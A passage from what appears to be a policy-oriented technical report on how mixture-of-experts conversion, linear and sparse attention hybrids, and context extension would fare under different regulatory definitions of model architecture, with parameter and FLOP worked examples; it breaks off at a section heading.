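A dense layer is a limiting case of this design, with one expert and *k* = 1. The expert's share is always 1 because softmax has only one expert to weight. A dense layer is also a sparse layer with many small experts that all run. An engineer can cut a feed-forward part with 16,384 units into eight slices of 2,048, and the slices' outputs add up to exactly the original output. *Marco-MoE* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts its conversion of a dense model from this identity.

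### Total and active parameters

Take a dense model with 7 billion parameters, 5 billion of them in its feed-forward layers. If a developer copies each of those layers into eight experts and uses two per token, the sizes (leaving out the tiny router) are

total = 2 + 8 × 5 = 42 billion

active = 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 billion

Training compute depends on the number of active weights, so each token takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, up from 4.2 × 10¹⁰ for the dense model. But the hardware has to store all 42 billion weights, which at two bytes each take 84 gigabytes, up from 14.

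The gap between total and active parameters can be much wider. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion per token, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026).

A FLOP limit automatically counts active parameters, but a parameter limit has to specify whether it covers total or active parameters. The research supports counting both. In the theoretical error bound of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the number of active parameters determines how fast error falls with more data, and the number of experts appears only inside a logarithm. But *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits measured losses with a formula that needs total parameters, active parameters and the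 amount of data. In *EMO* (2026), Jin, Shi and colleagues held active parameters at 1.1 billion and found that a model with 128 experts reached a clearly lower loss than models with 16 or 32.

So a rule that counted only active parameters would let developers add experts, and some capability, without increasing the model's counted size. A rule that counted only total parameters would treat the 42-billion-parameter model like a dense model of that size, which does three and a half times as much computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 has fewer active parameters than the dense Llama 3.1 405B but more total parameters. It outscored the Llama model on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, although the two also differ in training data.

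FLOP can also understate how long a model with many experts takes to train. Jin and colleagues found that increasing the number of experts from 8 to 128, with 4 billion active parameters, left the theoretical FLOP unchanged but made each training step take 1.72 times as long. The chips spent more time exchanging data and ran many small multiplications inefficiently.

### Copying a dense layer into experts

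Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) set out the basic method in *Sparse Upcycling*. They copied a trained model's feed-forward part into every expert, kept attention and the other parts as they were, added a router with random weights, and continued training. In their main language experiments, they converted half of the feed-forward layers. The converted versions of T5, a family of Google language models, scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense counterparts on the SuperGLUE language tests after 46% to 55% extra training.

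Whether the converted model initially gives the same outputs as the dense one depends on the order in which the router selects experts and applies softmax. If the router picks the top two experts and then applies softmax to their scores, the two shares add up to 1. Because the experts are identical, the output is unchanged whichever two it picks. If the router applies softmax to all eight scores and then keeps the top two, each share starts at about an eighth, and the layer's output shrinks to about a quarter of its proper size. At NVIDIA, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) found in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* that applying softmax first nevertheless produced better models. They suspect that this order keeps information about how high the scores are, which the other order discards.

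Smaller experts make it harder to preserve the dense model's function. He et al. cut each layer into eight slices and copied every slice eight times, for 64 experts with 8 active. The new model matches the dense one only if the router picks exactly one copy of each slice. To ensure this, they repeated the same set of eight starting router weights for each slice's copies. If the third copy of one slice scores highest, the third copies of the other slices get the same score, so the router picks those eight copies.

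Each share is then only about 1/64, so the researchers multiplied both weight matrices of every expert by 4. The model's nonlinear function squares its input, which means the first factor counts twice and the second once:

4² × 4 = 64

This restores the output approximately, since the shares are only roughly equal. NVIDIA's training software now includes the method as a standard feature, so a company can use it without a research team. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the feature.

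Even if the converted model exactly matches the original at first, the match lasts only until training changes the weights. He et al. compared the experts with the original layers after training. At a low, constant learning rate, the cosine similarity (1 means the weights point in the same direction) stayed close to 1. When they raised the learning rate again, it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model ended up better. The learning rate, a training setting, therefore affects how far the converted model moves from the one that the old safety tests covered.

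Some developers give up the exact match because identical experts are slow to specialize. Jiang and colleagues replaced a random part of each expert's weights with new random numbers. This makes the experts differ but discards some of what the dense model had learned. *SPRI* (2026) instead derives the differences from the dense model's own weights to avoid this loss.

### What conversion costs and gains

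In *DivMoE*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a dense model on mathematics, code, science and general web text. They then cut each copy's feed-forward layers in half to make eight experts. Each token uses two of these experts. Jin and colleagues instead added experts during a single training run, doubling the number four times, from 8 to 128, but keeping 8 active throughout. The table shows the results, with FLOP estimated as six operations per active parameter per token.

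| Conversion | Total and active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 15B model, 64 small experts, 8 active | Active about 15B | 1 trillion | 9 × 10²² | 66.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; 65.3% for the dense model with the same extra training |
| He and colleagues, 15B model, 8 full-size experts, 2 active | Active about 25B | 1 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 67.6% on the same test |
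| Jiang and colleagues, 0.6B model, 256 experts, 8 active | 17.3B, 0.86B active | 5.1 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | After post-training, matches or beats models with several times as many active parameters |
| Lou and colleagues, 1.7B model, 8 experts, 2 active | 5.4B, about 1.7B active | 540 billion | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 55.6% average on 15 tests; 51.6% for the best rival conversion |
| Jin and colleagues, from 8 to 128 experts, 8 active | 9.6B, 1.1B active at the end | 1.92 trillion (whole run) | 1.3 × 10²² | Loss of 1.017, against 0.994 with 128 experts throughout; 10% fewer GPU hours |

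In the NVIDIA experiment, most of the improvement came from additional training. The original 15-billion-parameter model scored 59.3%. Training the dense model on another trillion tokens raised its score by 6 points, and converting it to a mixture-of-experts model added only 0.9 or 2.3 points more. Freezing the architecture would have prevented only the gain from conversion.

Lou and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the starting weights, which don't appear in a diagram of the layer. They tested one older method, which partly re-randomizes the experts, with large and small experts on the same data. The model with large experts averaged 50.2%. The one with small experts averaged 23.2%, hardly better than the 22.2% of a sparse model trained from scratch. They conclude that small experts cut from a single dense model tend to collapse, with the router relying on a few of them. But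 Jiang and colleagues got strong models using the same kind of re-randomization with up to 256 small experts. They also rescaled the weights and trained on about ten times as many tokens, so the collapse may be avoidable.

Conversion is attractive mainly to someone who already has a dense model and can afford only a short period of training. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained converted models for various lengths of time and fitted the loss with

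*L* = *A*·*D*₁^(−α₁)·*D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log *D*₁) + *c*

where *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the dense training, *D*₂ the number after conversion, and *c* the loss that no amount of data removes. More dense training lowers the starting loss. But it also brings the exponent of *D*₂ closer to zero, so the converted model improves more slowly. The likely reason is that a thoroughly trained layer is already near its best, which makes it harder for its copies to become different from one another.

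This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a sparse model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the dense model's training budget to catch up with a converted one. *OLMoE* (2024) tested conversion on a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens. According to Liew and colleagues, the model trained from scratch needed less than 100% in that case. They put the break-even point for eight experts copied from a model of that size at about 4 billion tokens, and it falls as models grow. Their largest models had only 7 billion parameters in total, so the break-even point for frontier models is a guess.

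A company with a large budget would therefore usually start from scratch, unless the law made that harder than further training. MIRI's draft agreement restricts further training more tightly, limiting it to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. NVIDIA's version with small experts would fall just under the 10²³ limit, and its version with full-size experts would exceed it. Lou and colleagues' 5.4-billion-parameter model would need no approval.

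### Splitting a layer without adding weights

A developer can also divide the existing weights among experts instead of copying them. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) split each feed-forward layer into experts and built a router to choose among them. The models then used 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters per token and kept over 95% of their original performance. Using a quarter of the feed-forward parameters in the 7-billion-parameter example would reduce the active parameters to 3.25 billion and leave the total at 7 billion.

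Splitting changes the model's outputs only once the router starts skipping slices, and developers disagree about how much training is then needed to restore the model's performance. *LLaMA-MoE* (2024) continues pre-training after the split. In *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) run a small sample of text through the model to see which units are active on nearly every token and which only on some. They keep the first group always on, turn the second into the experts, and calculate the router from the same statistics. Further training is optional. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) also converts dense models without training.

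*MASKerade* (2026) freezes the dense model's feed-forward weights and learns a set of masks, each of which switches off some connections. The router picks masks for each token, so the "experts" are different subsets of the same weights. Multiplying the number of experts by their size would count the same weights several times.

Engineers can also convert a mixture-of-experts model into a dense one. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes keeping the most important experts, or averaging similar ones, and joining the results side by side into one dense layer. An inspector who finds a dense model therefore cannot assume its developer trained it as one.

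### Settings that developers change most easily

Adding experts does not always improve a model, although the number of experts looks like an ordinary size. He et al. went from 8 experts to 256, shrinking each one to keep computation constant. The gains stopped at 64, and in the 15-billion-parameter model 256 experts did slightly worse than 64. The number of experts can also change during training. Jin et al. changed it four times in one run, and the loss jumped after each doubling and recovered within about 10,000 steps. A regulator who approved only the final design would not have reviewed the four earlier ones.

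An operator can change the number of active experts after training without changing any weights. Running four experts per token instead of two in the 42-billion-parameter model would raise the active parameters from 12 to 22 billion. How well this works depends on training. In *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025), a model trained with one active expert averaged 54.2% across several tests, while one trained with two averaged 43.7% when it ran with one. The paper proposes varying the number during training. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied it between 6 and 10 and got better results than training with a fixed 8, both when the model ran with the default 8 and at nearby settings. A change to the training recipe can therefore let an operator change the design later with less loss of performance.

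A shared expert runs on every token, alongside the ones the router picks. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts in each sparse layer, and each token uses eight of the routed ones. When He and colleagues held the computation constant, they saw no benefit from shared experts. In *FineRMoE* (2026), the shared expert starts as a copy of the whole dense layer, and four numerical settings determine how the conversion program builds the other experts. Some values reproduce plain copying and others plain splitting, so in that program two quite different designs differ only in their hyperparameter values.

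### Balancing the load with a rule

Routers tend to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training while the others stay useless. Developers usually address this in the training recipe, by adding a penalty to the loss for uneven use of the experts. He et al. found that training without the penalty left some experts dead, while too large a penalty interfered with learning language.

DeepSeek-V3 mainly uses a rule instead. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but leaves out when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each overloaded expert and raises the bias of each underloaded one by a fixed amount γ, which DeepSeek set to 0.001. Suppose two experts with scores of 0.62 and 0.60 compete for the last place, and the first has been overloaded for 15 steps while the second has been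 underloaded. With the biases, their scores are 0.605 and 0.615, so the second expert runs, and the model weights its output by the original 0.60. For the last 500 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens, DeepSeek froze the biases by setting γ to zero.

These biases are hard to classify. Like weights, they change during training and remain in the finished model, but no gradient adjusts them. DeepSeek's report describes the balancing rule under "Architecture", but lists the number of experts under "Model Hyper-Parameters" and γ under "Training Hyper-Parameters".

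A penalty can achieve the same result. DeepSeek trained 1-billion-parameter models with either the bias rule or a penalty that balances the load over a whole batch of text, and both methods reached a loss of 2.253. A penalty that balances the load within each text gave 2.258. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak per-text penalty, so *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that describing the model as having no balance loss is inaccurate.

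Developers can also balance the use of experts by limiting which ones each token can use. Lou and colleagues let each token use at most one expert from each of their four subject groups. This adds no weights and doesn't change the loss, but it rules out some combinations of experts. DeepSeek-V3 similarly limited each token to experts on at most four machines to reduce network traffic, so a decision about how to divide work among computers affected the model's outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the newer models drop this limit and use a different function to calculate the router's scores. In their first few layers, a fixed formula assigns experts by the token's identity instead of a learned router.

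### How the rules would classify these changes

The table compares each changed model with the one before it.

| Change | Family | Graph | Shape | Full-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer to 8 experts with 2 active | Same, if the family is "transformer" | New, unless the approved diagram allows any number of experts | New | New |
| 64 experts to 128, or 8 active experts to 6 | Same | Same | New | New |
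| Adding a shared expert, a balancing bias or a limit on combinations | Same | New | New | New |
| A different γ or balance penalty | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Under the family definition, whether a sparse model has a different architecture from a dense one depends on which name people use. DeepSeek's report describes V3 as "still within the Transformer" framework, but its benchmark table has an "Architecture" row that lists some models as "MoE" and others as "Dense". The graph definition has a different loophole, because a dense layer is a sparse layer with one expert. A developer could draw an approved dense model with a router and one expert per layer, then call adding seven more experts a change of size. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set a permitted range for the number of experts, which brings the rule closer to the shape definition.

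Under a whitelist, inspectors would check both the sparse design and the method of conversion if the training run was large enough. They would miss conversions that involve no training, such as Pei and colleagues' method. A cap on opaque serial depth would allow nearly all of these changes, since extra experts add few steps.

Rules based on scale could classify the same model in opposite ways. Making 400 copies of each feed-forward layer in the 7-billion-parameter example would bring the total to China's threshold of 2 trillion parameters, but each token would use only 12 billion of them and the training FLOP could stay small. A behavioural rule avoids choosing a measure of scale, but the company would have to test the model with every number of active experts it planned to use.

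## Attention variants: from softmax to linear attention and state-space hybrids

Turning a dense model into a mixture-of-experts doesn't change its attention layers, but developers also replace those, mainly because they need a lot of compute and memory on long texts. A softmax attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length. The layer must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache in memory.

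### From softmax to a running state

For the token at position *i*, softmax attention calculates

outputᵢ = Σ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) vⱼ / Σ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

where both sums run over every token *j* up to *i*. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ). The feature map φ is a fixed function that turns a vector into another list of numbers, all positive. Every term in a sum now contains the same factor φ(qᵢ), which can therefore move outside the sum:

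outputᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀZᵢ

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ and Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

Once the model has added a token to S and Z, it can discard that token's key and value. This makes the layer a recurrent neural network, which reads a text step by step and updates a fixed-size internal state.

In a small example, two tokens have keys with the features (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 2) and values of 10 and 20, and the query has the features (1, 1). Comparing the query with each token gives scores of 1 and 3, so the output is (1 × 10 + 3 × 20) / 4 = 17.5. A running state gives the same output. It holds S = 10 × (0.5, 0.5) + 20 × (1, 2) = (25, 45) and Z = (0.5, 0.5) + (1, 2) = (1.5, 2.5). The dot products of the query with S and Z are 70 and 4, and 70 / 4 = 17.5.

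If each key, value and feature vector has 128 numbers, the state S of one linear attention head holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. The cache of a softmax head grows by 256 numbers per token, so it reaches the size of S at 64 tokens and is larger after that.

Softmax attention can't be rewritten this way because the exponential is an infinite series in powers of q·k, so its exact feature map would be infinitely long. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that a second-degree polynomial has a finite feature map, but the map's length is about *d*², so it would save work only on texts longer than *d*² tokens, or 16,384 for keys of length 128. For their experiments, they chose a φ that gives *x* + 1 for positive numbers and eˣ for negative ones. A model that switches from softmax to linear attention therefore computes a different function, even if every weight stays the same.

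By contrast, a linear attention layer can run as two different programs that compute the same function. Developers usually train it by processing all positions in parallel, then generate text with the running state. A regulator who drew the graph from the code would therefore find different architectures in training and in use.

### Forgetting and correcting

Adding every token to the same state causes interference, because old entries never leave. Some designs address this by shrinking the state before each addition, and they usually omit the division by Z. With a decay factor of 0.5, S in the example becomes 0.5 × (5, 5) + (20, 40) = (22.5, 42.5), and the query returns 65 instead of 70. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used a form called Lightning Attention with a fixed decay for each head. Mamba-2, a recurrent design from 2024, calculates the decay from each token.

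Decay cannot correct a single entry. Suppose a text first gives a ferry's departure as 10 and then as 20, and both tokens have the same key. Plain linear attention adds the two values, so the query reads 30. The delta rule first looks up what the state already holds for that key, then writes only the difference. It finds 10, adds another 10, and the query reads 20. With a decay factor α and a writing strength β, the update is

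Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + β kₜ(vₜ − αSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The Chinese company Moonshot AI extended Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention, which has a separate decay factor for each feature of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet's if all the factors are equal. An approved list that included Kimi Delta Attention would therefore also cover Gated DeltaNet, unless it specified otherwise.

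The delta rule also brings parts of a training recipe into the model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a step of gradient descent on the error in recalling a value, with β as the learning rate and the decay as a kind of weight decay. The numbers in S change while the model reads a text and disappear afterwards, so they are not weights. But a rule that counted learning rates as part of the training recipe would need an explicit exception for β.

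### State-space models as attention

State-space models come from a different tradition, the mathematics of systems that change over time. They update a hidden state *h* from an input *x* and read an output *y* from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

*Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, connects these models to attention through a result called state-space duality. If Aₜ is a single number aₜ, the state is the same as in linear attention with decay: B acts as the key, *x* as the value and C as the query. Writing out all the steps gives

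yₜ = Σ (aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ)(Cₜ·Bₛ)xₛ, summed over *s* up to *t*

This looks like attention without softmax, with each score multiplied by the decay since that token. In the two-token example with a decay of 0.5, the scores after decay are 0.5 and 3. The output is 0.5 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 65, the same as from the running state.

No general mathematical line separates attention from state-space models. A rule that allowed linear attention with decay but prohibited state-space models would both allow and prohibit the same calculation. Softmax attention is outside this equivalence, so the use of softmax is a better dividing line than the names of the two traditions.

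### Milder ways to save memory and computation

Several variants keep softmax but use less memory. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. MiniMax-M2 has 48 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each query head had its own keys and values. Latent attention instead stores a compressed summary of each token. According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, the compressed cache in Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes about 1.1 kilobytes per token per layer, compared with 48 kilobytes for ordinary attention of the same shape.

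A sliding window lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, which fixes the size of the cache. Full attention is equivalent to a window as long as the text. *Power-based Partial Attention* (2026) describes a single parameter, *p*, that moves a model gradually from a sliding window (*p* = 0) to full attention (*p* = 1), so any boundary between the two would have to be set at a value of *p*.

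Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small added part called the indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still scores every token, but with much less computation than full attention. Sparse attention therefore saves computation, but the model still has to keep all the earlier tokens in its cache, since a later query may select any of them.

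DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze all the other weights and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the existing attention scores. It then turned on the selection and trained the whole model on 943.7 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as the original and scored four points higher on one independent long-text test. DeepSeek calls the change to attention the model's only architectural modification.

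A developer can also change a model's attention without changing its original weights. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes training an indexer for four frozen Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then replacing their attention with a sparse version.

### Hybrids in released models

Most developers who use linear attention keep some full-attention layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) covers 140 architectures released between July 2023 and May 2026, including 61 such hybrids. The median hybrid used full attention in a sixth of its layers, and 57% of hybrids used it in between a twelfth and a quarter of their layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H used it in fewer than a twelfth.

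| Model | Layers that can look back over the whole text | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (October 2025) | 7 of 27 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 1 in 4 | Gated DeltaNet |
| MiniMax-M2 (October 2025) | All 62 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 24 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 24 of 93, sparse | Kimi Delta Attention |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (November 2026) | 1 in 4 | Kimi Delta Attention |

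Moonshot chose its ratio of linear to full attention layers by experiment. It trained small 16-layer models with the same amount of computation and measured perplexity on new text, where lower is better. According to *Kimi Linear*, full attention alone scored 5.77. One linear layer for each full layer gave 5.66, three gave 5.65, seven gave 5.70 and fifteen gave 5.82. In a larger comparison on 1.4 trillion tokens, the hybrid with three linear layers per full layer beat full attention on every task the team evaluated. It also needed up to 75% less cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

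The choice of linear layer also affects performance. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. These useful gains come from giving each feature its own decay factor, which some readings of the graph definition would not count as an architectural change.

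MiniMax reached a less favourable conclusion. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed Lightning Attention with full attention and seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks. At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in reasoning that combines several facts. Sun, who led the pre-training of M2, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the company could write new tests for a known weakness, but couldn't tell whether they would predict performance at still larger scales. Sun adds that architectures behave differently with different data and optimizers, so a change in the training data could reverse a result.

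The two companies tested different linear layers. Lightning Attention has a fixed decay and no delta rule. In Moonshot's small memory tests, Mamba-2, which also lacks the delta rule, failed all three tasks, while Kimi Delta Attention did best. Better linear layers may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Moonshot has since used nearly the same mix in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. This shows that a hybrid can work at the scale of the largest open models, although a release is weaker evidence than a comparison with an otherwise identical full-attention model.

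Developers have also begun to combine the methods. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka reports that K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 linear layers and makes the other 24 sparse, selecting up to 2,048 tokens per query. MiniMax returned to full attention in M2, then moved to sparse attention in M3. DeepSeek-V4 has no linear layers but compresses the cache along the length of the text before selecting from it. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a million tokens of context, the Pro version needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

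### Converting a trained transformer

Developers can also convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes the usual two-stage method. The developer first trains each new linear layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces. The developer then uses distillation, training the converted model to match the original's next-token probabilities. The researchers used Gated DeltaNet to replace 75% of the full-attention layers in two models of 4 and 7 billion parameters.

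Copying a transformer's query, key and value matrices isn't enough to convert it, because a transformer has no equivalent of the decay and writing strength. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found in *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) that a converted model often starts with poor settings for these, and that much of its training goes into correcting them. They instead calculate the starting values from the original model's attention patterns. According to *ET* (2026), other methods differ mainly in how they start: LoLCATs matches attention outputs, Liger concentrates on the starting values of the gates, and MOHAWK distills in stages.

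The choice of layers to replace can depend on the data. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) prepares a linear substitute for every attention layer, then swaps them in one by one while checking performance on a chosen task. Two companies using this method on the same model could end up with different designs, one for contracts and one for computer code. *DASH* (2026) searches for a hybrid design by using gradient descent to choose full, window or linear attention for each layer.

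The share of full attention that a hybrid keeps has a large effect on its performance. Chen and colleagues compile results from *The Mamba in the Llama*, which converted Llama 3 8B to hybrids with Mamba-2. As the share of attention layers kept rose from none to half, the score on the chat test MT-Bench rose from 5.64 to 7.32. The score on another chat test rose from 14.5 to 26.8, compared with 22.9 for the original model. More generally, they report that distilling a transformer into a pure state-space model leaves its language nearly intact but destroys its ability to find exact details in the text. Restoring a few attention heads brings this ability back.

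Converting to sparse attention is easier. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion active parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, switched it from full to sparse attention, and trained it on 400 billion more. The table compares it with models that used full or sparse attention from the start and were trained on the same 3 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted to sparse |
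|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Finding details in 8,000 tokens (RULER) | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |

MiniMax had less success converting to sliding windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company continued training M2 variants for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. General-knowledge scores barely differed, at 85.6% against 85.5%. On a test of picking out common words, the two designs tied at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the converted model scored 72 and the original 90. In contrast, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention once a learned setting let each head give little attention to any token.

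Sun says this setting did not cause M2's trouble. He says the heads that find details across a whole text form early in pre-training, and later training can hardly move them to other layers. In Lai and colleagues' table, the model that was sparse from the start was better at finding details than the converted one, which fits this account. If Sun is right, two models with identical designs and similar data can differ in ability because the attention in one was changed late in training, so an inspector would need to know a model's history as well as its final architecture.

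*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) acknowledges that its method for converting a transformer into a hybrid may also weaken instruction-following and alignment, because it trains on ordinary web text after the original model has gone through post-training. The paper calls this a common shortcoming of existing ways to distill a transformer into a hybrid. It does not measure the loss, but a regulator has good reason to require new tests before relying on safety evidence from the original model.

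### Fixed or growing memory as a dividing line

A regulator might separate transformers from recurrent models by asking whether the memory for earlier text grows with the text's length. Engineers can answer this from the design, and the answer reflects a difference in ability. A state with a fixed number of bits can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, however good the training. On the RULER benchmark, Chen and colleagues list scores of 84 to 95 for hybrids and about 20 for xLSTM-7B, a purely recurrent model. The tests used texts of different lengths, but the gap is too wide for length to be the main reason.

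A hybrid with one full-attention layer in four falls on the same side of the line as a transformer because its memory still grows with context length, though about a quarter as fast. For Kimi K3, SGLang's figures imply about 27 gigabytes per GPU at a million tokens, compared with about 105 if all 93 layers used latent attention. Memory would also grow in a model with one full-attention layer in a hundred, so a developer could replace nearly all the attention in a transformer without crossing the line. A transformer that used sliding windows in every layer would cross it, even though only its mask had changed.

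The regulator could instead require a minimum share of full-attention layers, but then a single layer could decide whether a model complies. Kimi K3's share is 24/93, or 25.8%, because Moonshot made every fourth layer a full-attention layer and added another at the end. If that last layer were linear, the share would be 23/93, or 24.7%, just below a minimum of a quarter. The share is also a poor guide to memory, since DeepSeek-V4 reduced its cache by 90% without any linear layers. A limit on bytes per token would restrict memory directly, but then storing the same cache at lower precision would count as a change of architecture.

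A test based on fixed memory has two further difficulties. Every released model has a maximum text length, so a lawyer could argue that its memory is bounded. And a recurrent model that can search its own files has a growing store outside the network. The test is therefore clear only for a bare model with no limit on its input, which is not what companies release. It would be somewhat useful for distinguishing purely recurrent models, but it would allow nearly all the changes to attention that developers are making.

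### How the definitions and rules apply

| Change | Family | Graph | Shape | Full-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer key-value heads | Same | Same | New | New |
| Full attention to a sliding window | Same | Same, if the window is a size | New | New |
| Adding a sparse indexer | Same | New | New | New |
| Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention | Same | Same, if the number of decay factors is a size | New | New |
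| Three layers in four made linear | Depends on the name | New | New | New |

The family definition is weakest here because the names are flexible. DeepSeek says V4 retains the transformer architecture, despite its new attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues call their design a "linear transformer" but show that it is a recurrent network. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists the architecture only as "Mixture-of-Experts", which omits the linear layers. The graph definition captures the largest changes, but it needs a rule that treats the parallel and running-state forms of a linear layer as one graph. It would also count moving a full-attention layer from fourth to fifth place as a new architecture, even if the ratio of layer types stayed the same.

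A whitelist would treat these conversions very differently depending on their size. If V3.2 uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, its sparse training took about

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 943.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP

That is twice the limit for further training in MIRI's draft agreement, so DeepSeek could not have made the change even with a listed technique. Lai and colleagues' conversion took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and would need approval. Small conversions to linear attention would usually stay below the threshold.

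A cap on opaque serial depth would probably allow all the released hybrids, since Redwood Research puts the depth of DeltaNet layers only moderately above that of ordinary attention. The effect of rules based on computation would depend on how the computation is counted. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token leaves out attention scores, so it gives the same figure for full and sparse attention. A count of every operation would give a lower figure for sparse attention. At a million tokens, MiniMax's version needs 28.4 times less computation per token than full attention, and a developer could use the saved computation for more training.

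A behavioural rule would have to require testing converted models on texts as long as those they will handle in use. M2's sliding-window variants lost little performance on texts under 32,000 tokens but much more on longer ones, and the standard benchmarks did not reveal the weakness in MiniMax's first hybrid. A monitor that reads long records of an AI agent's actions needs the same ability to find details, so a company that converted its monitor to save money would have to retest it too.

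## Extending the context window

More efficient attention makes long texts practical to process, but a model must also handle positions that never occurred in its training. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including those it has already written. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, had a window of 4,096 tokens. Some developers now advertise windows of a million tokens or more, usually achieved by extending the model's window late in training.

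### How rotary encoding works

Most current models represent word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before comparing a query with a key, the model turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position *m*, the angle for pair *j* is

*m*·θⱼ, with θⱼ = *b*^(−2*j*/*d*)

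where *d* is the length of a key, *j* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1, and *b* is a constant called the base, originally 10,000. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, the pair adds

|*q*ⱼ|·|*k*ⱼ|·cos((*m* − *n*)·θⱼ + φⱼ)

to the score, where φⱼ is the angle between the two arrows before turning. Only the distance *m* − *n* matters, so moving a whole sentence further down a text leaves the rotations between its own words unchanged.

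A key of 128 numbers has 64 pairs, which turn at very different speeds. The fastest completes a turn about every 6 tokens and helps the model tell neighbouring words apart. The slowest needs about 54,000 tokens, so it turns only 27 degrees over Llama 2's window. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, reports that 36 of the 128 numbers, or 18 pairs, do not complete a turn within that window. At 32,768 tokens the slowest pair would reach 217 degrees, far outside the range covered in training.

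The formula can still be computed at such positions, but the result is useless. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that the perplexity of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 7.2 to over 1,000 at twice its window. Training on longer texts without changing the encoding extended the usable window very slowly, from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560 after 10,000 steps.

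### From 4,096 to 32,768 tokens

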